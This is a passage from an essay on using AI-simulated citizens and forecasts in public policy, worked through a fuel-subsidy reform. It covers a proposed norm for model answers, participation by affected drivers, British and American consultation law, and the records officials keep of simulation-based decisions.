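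If the system withholds the figure, an official who needs a number for a spreadsheet may invent one. It is better to give the count behind the percentage. "Large protests followed three of the last twelve price rises" is still short, and unlike "25%" it shows the reader how little evidence there is. A standard 95% interval for three cases out of twelve runs from about 9% to 53%. Even that range assumes that the next price rise will resemble the earlier ones, which is doubtful if that rise is much larger.

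### A graded norm

No developer has published a rule made for forecasts of public reaction. The following norm is a proposal that combines parts of the existing policies with the evidence on accuracy:

1. Answer freely when a person can judge each item in the answer, as with objections to a leaflet or ways in which a price rise could lead to a strike.
2. When the user asks how many people or how likely something is, give reasons, the record of similar cases and a range. Suggest real data that would give a better answer, such as a survey or a list of past protests.
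3. Give no single figure for support or unrest unless the same method has passed tests on similar questions. If it has, give its typical error alongside the figure.
4. When only part of a request is harmful, help with the rest and explain what the answer leaves out.
5. Refuse to identify organisers for punishment or surveillance, to rank groups or neighbourhoods for police action, or to write messages that exploit a group's fears. Do this whoever is asking.

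Rules 1 to 3 deal with answers that may be wrong, so they can be relaxed as the evidence improves. For example, most of the models in Vivalt's study gave well-calibrated ranges for the results of economic experiments. A model with that record could reasonably give a central estimate for the average effect of a cash payment in a similar trial. Rule 5 deals with answers that would help someone do harm, so it should not be relaxed, however accurate the model is.

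Rule 3 arguably holds models to a higher standard than officials, who guess all the time. The stricter standard makes sense because a minister usually knows when a colleague is guessing, while a figure from a simulation of 10,000 people looks like a measurement. The rule also withholds very little useful information, because the model can still give the range and everything that led to it.

### Five requests

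The norm leads to different responses as the requests become more dangerous:

| Request | Response | What the model should provide |
|---|---|---|
| "Read this leaflet as six different citizens and tell me what confuses or annoys them." | Answer | A list of possible objections, with no claim about how common they are |
| "What share of adults would support the reform if poor households got a cash payment?" | Answer with a range | Reasons for and against, a wide range, and a design for a quick survey |
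| "How likely is a large protest in the capital within 30 days?" | Answer with a range | The record of past price rises, and signs that would raise or lower the risk |
| "Where should we store food and medicine in case protests close the roads?" | Narrow | A ranking of places by how badly a closure would hurt them |
| "Which district should we police before Saturday's march?" | Refuse the ranking | Help with planning a safe march |

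Testing the leaflet is the easiest case, but a follow-up request can change whether the model should help. If the simulated minibus driver doesn't understand how to claim compensation, the model can clarify that paragraph. If the official then asks for a version that makes drivers afraid of losing their licences for striking, the model should refuse, because that version manipulates a particular group.

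When asked about support, a model might estimate it at between 35% and 65% and add that nobody has tested its estimates on this reform. That range is too wide to settle the decision, so the ministry needs the survey. The model can also draft the two versions of the question that the survey needs to measure the payment's effect.

An answer about protest in the capital should start with the past frequency, which is three protests after twelve price rises. It can then explain that a strike call from the drivers' union would raise the risk and a public agreement between the union and the ministry would lower it. If the user asks for one figure, the model should repeat that no forecast of this kind has a tested record and offer the past frequency instead. The ministry may still decide that talks are worth opening at any probability in the range.

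The relief organisation might expect a map of the districts most likely to protest, but police could use the same map. The model can help without drawing one. Suppose 40,000 people in a hill district depend on a single road and their clinic has two days' supply of insulin, while the port district has four roads and a large hospital. The hill district needs supplies more urgently, even if the port is more likely to have a protest. Leaving out the likelihood of protest makes the plan somewhat less efficient, which is a real disadvantage for the people the organisation serves. It is tolerable here because the organisation can still use the food and medicine if the roads stay open.

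The police request is the hardest because police also have a duty to protect people, as the violence at the Southport mosque showed. A model can help plan protection for a mosque that has received threats, since that request is based on evidence of a specific danger. Asking which district to police before a march is instead based on suspicion of everyone who lives there. The forecast may well be wrong, and an accurate one could help the police stop people from attending a lawful protest.

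A general assistant should therefore refuse to rank the districts and explain why. It can still help with first aid, traffic, stewards and ways to keep the march calm. A police force that believes it needs more help should look for a system that the law permits, the supplier has approved and an outside body can inspect. Meanwhile, the force can write to the organisers, whose address is on their poster, and agree a route with them.

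## Keeping officials accountable and affected people involved

If the police write to the organisers of a march, the organisers can suggest another route, ask for more time or refuse. A simulated organiser could write the same reply, but no real person would have agreed to anything. Better testing won't remove this difference. The finance ministry would still have good reasons to meet minibus drivers even if a perfect simulation predicted that 51% of adults would support the fuel reform and that the drivers would strike for three days and then give up.

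### What an accurate prediction leaves out

At a meeting, the drivers can object, expect an answer, and bargain. Their union might accept the reform if the ministry let fares rise by 10% and waited until the end of the school year. The forecast of a three-day strike was right for the original plan, but the union would now be offering a different plan and promising not to strike if the ministry agreed to it. A simulated union could propose the same deal but couldn't keep its side of it. The drivers might also change their minds after seeing the ministry's figures, or the officials might change theirs.

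According to Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014), Lord Wilson said in the UK Supreme Court that public consultation should improve decisions, avoid the sense of injustice people feel when nobody asks them, and reflect the democratic principle. A perfect simulation could improve the ministry's decision, but the drivers would still know that nobody had asked them. As eWEEK puts it, legitimacy often comes from giving a voice to the people a decision affects most, which is different from matching the population statistically.

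Some writers value participation for what it does to the people who take part. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* distinguishes collecting citizens' preferences from forming citizens, and cites Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy. He thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but valued them because they taught people to take responsibility. This argument is weaker for the fuel reform, since one meeting with officials is unlikely to change anyone's character. A stronger reason to meet the drivers is what they can win or prevent there.

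Greater accuracy can also make a simulation more intrusive. The simulations that model real people most closely need data about them, and Novelli and colleagues point out that in politics these data may include people's opinions, which are especially sensitive. A driver might reasonably object to a ministry keeping a digital twin of him even if the twin were always accurate.

People have tried before to use computers to avoid political bargaining. In *SimPolitics*, McKelvey (2026) traces American efforts to model individual voters and the whole world, including World3, the computer model behind the Club of Rome's warnings about overpopulation. The book covers the 1960s to the late 1980s, when consultants, academics and peace activists built simulations to win campaigns and predict coups (Penguin Random House, *SimPolitics*). McKelvey wants this history to bring some humility to today's grand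 claims. McKelvey also observes that computers and people work at different speeds, which makes it harder to say who is acting. The ministry could run eight compensation schemes through a simulation in a morning, while the union needs two weeks to ask its members about one. If officials work at the computer's pace, they will decide before the union can reply.

Language models can do things that the programs of the 1960s could not, so history can't show that the newest simulations will fail. But McKelvey's point about speed applies even more strongly to a faster and more capable system.

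### Polls and experts also speak for other people

Defenders of simulation can reply that governments have always relied on stand-ins for the public. A poll of 1,000 adults represents millions who never took part, and a panel of economists may advise on policies that affect drivers they have never met. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), a podcast on political campaigns, the host summarises the view of Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology, that even focus groups of real people were always a kind of simulation. The Ash Center essay compares questioning a chatbot to analysing social media posts, which campaigns have done for a decade or more.

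The reply is right that simulating people should not require their consent. Imperial College simulated the people of Great Britain in an epidemic without asking their permission, and a rule requiring it would have prevented useful work. It is also true that a ministry that polled 1,000 people but refused to meet the union would not have consulted the drivers.

People who answer a poll speak for themselves, and they can refuse, give an unexpected answer or complain that the question was loaded. Experts can be identified, and a parliament or a public inquiry can make them explain their assumptions, as the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson had to do. Morris and colleagues call synthetic samples "predictions, not measurements" of public opinion. If a simulation gets something wrong about drivers, for example, the real drivers may never find out that it was used to represent them.

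Stromer-Galley also worries that leaders will use AI to estimate public opinion and then present the estimate to the public as fact. If the minister announced, based on a simulation, that most drivers accepted the reform, some drivers who opposed it might keep quiet because they believed they were in the minority.

### Three preconditions

Luo and colleagues propose three conditions that a simulation should meet before it informs a consequential decision. They don't estimate what meeting these would cost, so the ministry has to work out which it can afford.

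**Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral.** Simulations are often less accurate for these groups, but Luo and colleagues are more concerned that a simulation can turn past unfairness into a technical finding. Suppose 10,000 households in a remote district qualified for an earlier benefit, but only 2,000 claimed it because the office was a day's journey away. A simulation fitted to those records predicts that 2,000 will claim fuel compensation, so the ministry sets aside money for 2,000 and uses the same office. The prediction proves exactly right, but only because the other 8,000 households still can't easily reach the office and go without compensation.

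No test against official records would reveal this problem. Luo and colleagues therefore want developers to check such simulations against what the communities report, collect data with the communities' help, and state which differences within a group the model can't capture. Where this isn't possible, they would limit the simulation to other groups and state that limit prominently in the policy record.

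The most useful part of this is a few days of interviews in the remote district, which the ministry can afford and which would probably reveal the problem with the office. Leaving a group out of the simulation is also risky, because officials may then leave it out of the decision too. The ministry should leave a group out of the simulation only if it has another way to learn what the group needs.

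**People should not be simulated without their participation.** Luo and colleagues want affected people to help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model, not just comment on a finished one. If the model's results conflict with a community's own account, developers should treat the conflict as a failure of the model. Before the results inform a recommendation, the people concerned should receive them in plain language and have a formal chance to contest them.

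Meeting with affected people seems to defeat the purpose of a simulation that is meant to save time. Suppose the ministry holds four half-day meetings with 20 drivers and householders and pays each person $40 per meeting. It can afford the $3,200 total, but finding the people and holding the meetings could take two months, and the ministry has only one.

The ministry could have started consulting drivers earlier. A government that subsidises fuel knows it may one day have to cut the subsidy, and drivers don't need to know the date of any reform to explain how they buy fuel, set fares and decide whether to strike. If the ministry has done none of this, it can still spend an afternoon going through the model's assumptions with ten drivers. One of them might point out that most drivers rent their vehicles by the day, so they can't afford to strike for long unless the owners join in. This kind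 of participation is fairer and can also improve the model.

When the model conflicts with what affected people say, the ministry should investigate before deciding which is wrong. A union has good reason to exaggerate how long its members would strike, and people often misjudge what they will do. A union also may not speak for drivers who never joined.

Once the ministry has a panel of drivers, it can put many of its questions to them directly, which is a more awkward problem for the companies that sell simulations. The simulation is then most useful for questions that a small panel can't answer, such as how a strike might spread between cities.

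Simulations used to make policy need clear accountability, because when such a policy does harm, the developer, the ministry and the minister can each blame the others. Luo and colleagues want the official record to name whoever made each important choice. They also want someone other than the commissioning body to control the validation, and affected people to have a formal way to challenge both the simulation and its use. They add that American discrimination law generally requires a decision traceable to an identifiable person or body. If the ministry's supplier secretly decided which groups to simulate, a driver who lost out might have no decision to challenge in court.

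Naming the people responsible costs almost nothing. Independent validation costs more, but the national statistics office could do it alongside the ministry's survey. A right to challenge the simulation is the hardest to provide, because a challenge takes time and does little good once the price has gone up. The ministry could publish the compensation formula with the announcement and accept objections for 30 days before it fixes the final amounts.

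### Reports on how developers build and use simulations

Luo and colleagues also ask developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports". These build on model cards, the short documents in which AI developers describe how well a model performs. A report should explain who built the simulation, how, and whom they consulted. It should also give the validation results, with reasons for thinking they are sufficient, and state who is qualified to interpret the output.

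The history of use, including failures, would be the most valuable part for a buyer. Suppose an earlier customer used the same simulation to predict how many passengers a rise in bus fares would drive away, and the forecast was off by 12 percentage points. The finance ministry would learn more from that than from an average error across 50 survey questions. Developers would have to update the report after each new use, because the launch version would soon be out of date.

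A developer could write most of such a report from its existing files, so it should take little extra work. But developers have little reason to publicize their failures, and their government customers may not want theirs known either. Luo and colleagues hope that voluntary rules can work because few people build or use these simulations so far. They also argue that one visible failure could damage trust in the whole field, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. A ministry needn't wait for developers to volunteer, because it can refuse to buy from any that won't provide a report.

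### What political parties may do with simulated focus groups

*Fake Plastic Voters*, a guide for political parties by Novelli and colleagues, offers a more practical way to keep people involved, bringing in real people as the stakes rise. Its example follows an invented party with three campaign messages. Simulated swing voters respond most to message A, so the party drops C and tests A and B with two to three groups of real voters. These voters doubt A for reasons the simulation missed and respond more strongly to B. The party then simulates an opponent's attacks on B, finds that it is vulnerable on cost, rewrites it and tests it on another real group before paying for advertising. The example illustrates the procedure without showing that it produces better campaigns, but the finance ministry could follow the same steps with its leaflet.

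The guide also recommends that one team commission a simulation and another interpret it. A third group should have the power to demand a different simulation or a real focus group, and an outside auditor should check high-stakes uses. Novelli and colleagues worry that parties will otherwise move from testing their policies to choosing whichever policy the simulation predicts will be most popular.

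They would ban some uses no matter how accurate the simulation is. A party should not simulate another party's voters to design attacks on that party, or use personas to discourage a group from voting or to refine disinformation. A government has even less excuse for any of these, since it would be spending taxpayers' money.

### What consultation law requires

Whether a government has to consult depends on the country and the type of decision. In Britain, the main test of whether a consultation was fair is the Gunning principles, which a barrister put forward in a case against the London borough of Brent. Care England's *Moseley v Haringey LB* (2022) sets out the four requirements, which appear here in plainer words:

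| Requirement | How a simulation could help | What it could not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Consult early enough for people to influence the decision | It can suggest problems before officials write a proposal | The influence of real people on the outcome |
| Give enough reasons for people to think about the proposal and respond | It can find confusing passages in the consultation document | People who have thought about it |
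| Allow enough time | It can shorten the drafting | The weeks that a union needs to ask its members |
| Take the responses conscientiously into account | It can suggest what to look for in the responses | The responses themselves |

The Supreme Court first approved these principles in the Haringey case, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014). Haringey council had planned to cut the help that poorer residents received with council tax, a local tax on homes. As Monckton Chambers' *Supreme Court gives judgment in landmark consultation case* (2014) explains, the plan affected more than 36,000 people, but the council told them only about its preferred option. The court held that the council should also have outlined the realistic alternatives and explained why it had rejected them.

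Suppose a ministry uses a simulation to reduce eight compensation schemes to three. Under British law, if the other five were realistic, its consultation document would probably have to mention them and explain why they were dropped. The ministry could honestly say that its simulated citizens ranked them last, and drivers could then argue that this was a bad reason to drop them.

The case also shows how little a successful challenge may achieve. Michelle Moseley, the resident who won, had to start paying 19.8% of her council tax bill on 1 April 2013, according to a press summary from the UK Supreme Court. The court gave its judgment almost 19 months later. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014) reports that the court declared the consultation unlawful but did not order a new consultation, because that would have been disproportionate.

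American federal agencies make many kinds of rules through a procedure called notice and comment. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, an agency must publish notice of a proposed rule and let "interested persons" submit written data, views or arguments. It must then consider these submissions and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. Agencies must also address significant comments, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

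No court in either country appears to have ruled on whether simulated responses could count as consultation, but they almost certainly could not. A persona is not affected by the price of fuel and has no right to respond. Matching the public's percentages would also miss much of the purpose, because consultation is not a vote. If one clinic out of 500 says the price rise will stop its ambulances, an American agency must address that point, however few people raised it.

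An American agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause", such as when notice would be contrary to the public interest. It might argue, for example, that notice would lead people to hoard fuel. If that argument succeeded, the agency could act without comments, but it would still have to publish its reasons, and the simulation would not count as a substitute.

An agency may use a simulation as evidence, as long as the public can see and criticise it. Using AI to read real comments is a harder case. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already does this, and that former officials warn courts could overturn rules made with such help. A federal appeals court has said that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach an agency's duty to consider comments.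 A language model's summary could cause the same problem if it left out a clinic's comment.

### The record an official should keep

When the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked about one of Imperial's assumptions, Ferguson no longer had a record of the studies behind it. Srivastava and Bunge (2026), in *Digital Twins Are Not Enough. We Need Decision Twins*, propose that every consequential decision should leave a "decision receipt", which officials write while the reasons are still fresh. For the fuel reform, with invented details, it might look like this:

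| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Who commissioned the simulation | The deputy finance minister, on 1 March |
| What they asked | Which of eight compensation schemes would the public accept most readily? |
| What they left out, and who decided | Keeping the subsidy for buses only; the minister's office, because of the cost |
| Every run, including discarded ones | Nine planned runs, and two that the analysts discarded because the prompt omitted the cash payment |
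| Who validated it | The national statistics office, using 400 real adults; the model overstated support by 9 points |
| Whom the ministry consulted | The drivers' union, on 10 March; it objected that most drivers rent their vehicles |
| The decision, who made it and why | The minister chose the scheme that the simulation had ranked third, because it also covers drivers who rent |
| The forecast, and when to check it | Petrol sales will fall by 2% to 8% in the first three months; the national auditor will check on 1 August |

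Discarded runs belong in the record because anyone who tries often enough can get the answer they want. Suppose a scheme has no real advantage, and each run has a 20% chance of ranking it first by luck. The chance that it comes first at least once in ten independent runs is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89%. A minister who saw only the winning run would have no way of knowing about the other nine.

Nobody should rewrite the record after the event. Srivastava and Bunge describe a city that finds a mistake in the drainage map it used during a flood. The city should correct the map for future use but keep the faulty version, so that a reviewer can tell whether officials ignored a warning or made a mistake nobody could reasonably have noticed. Reviewers should judge the decision by what officials could have known at the time. The ministry's decision may have been careless even if petrol sales fall by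 5% as it forecast, and a bad result doesn't prove carelessness.

The ministry may have to keep the record secret until it announces the reform, but it should publish the record that day so that drivers can challenge it while the compensation can still change. The record also needs to name an official who must act if the forecast is wrong. If sales have fallen by 15% by August, many people are probably travelling less than the ministry expected. The official should then review the compensation payments and find out which other decisions relied on the same simulation.
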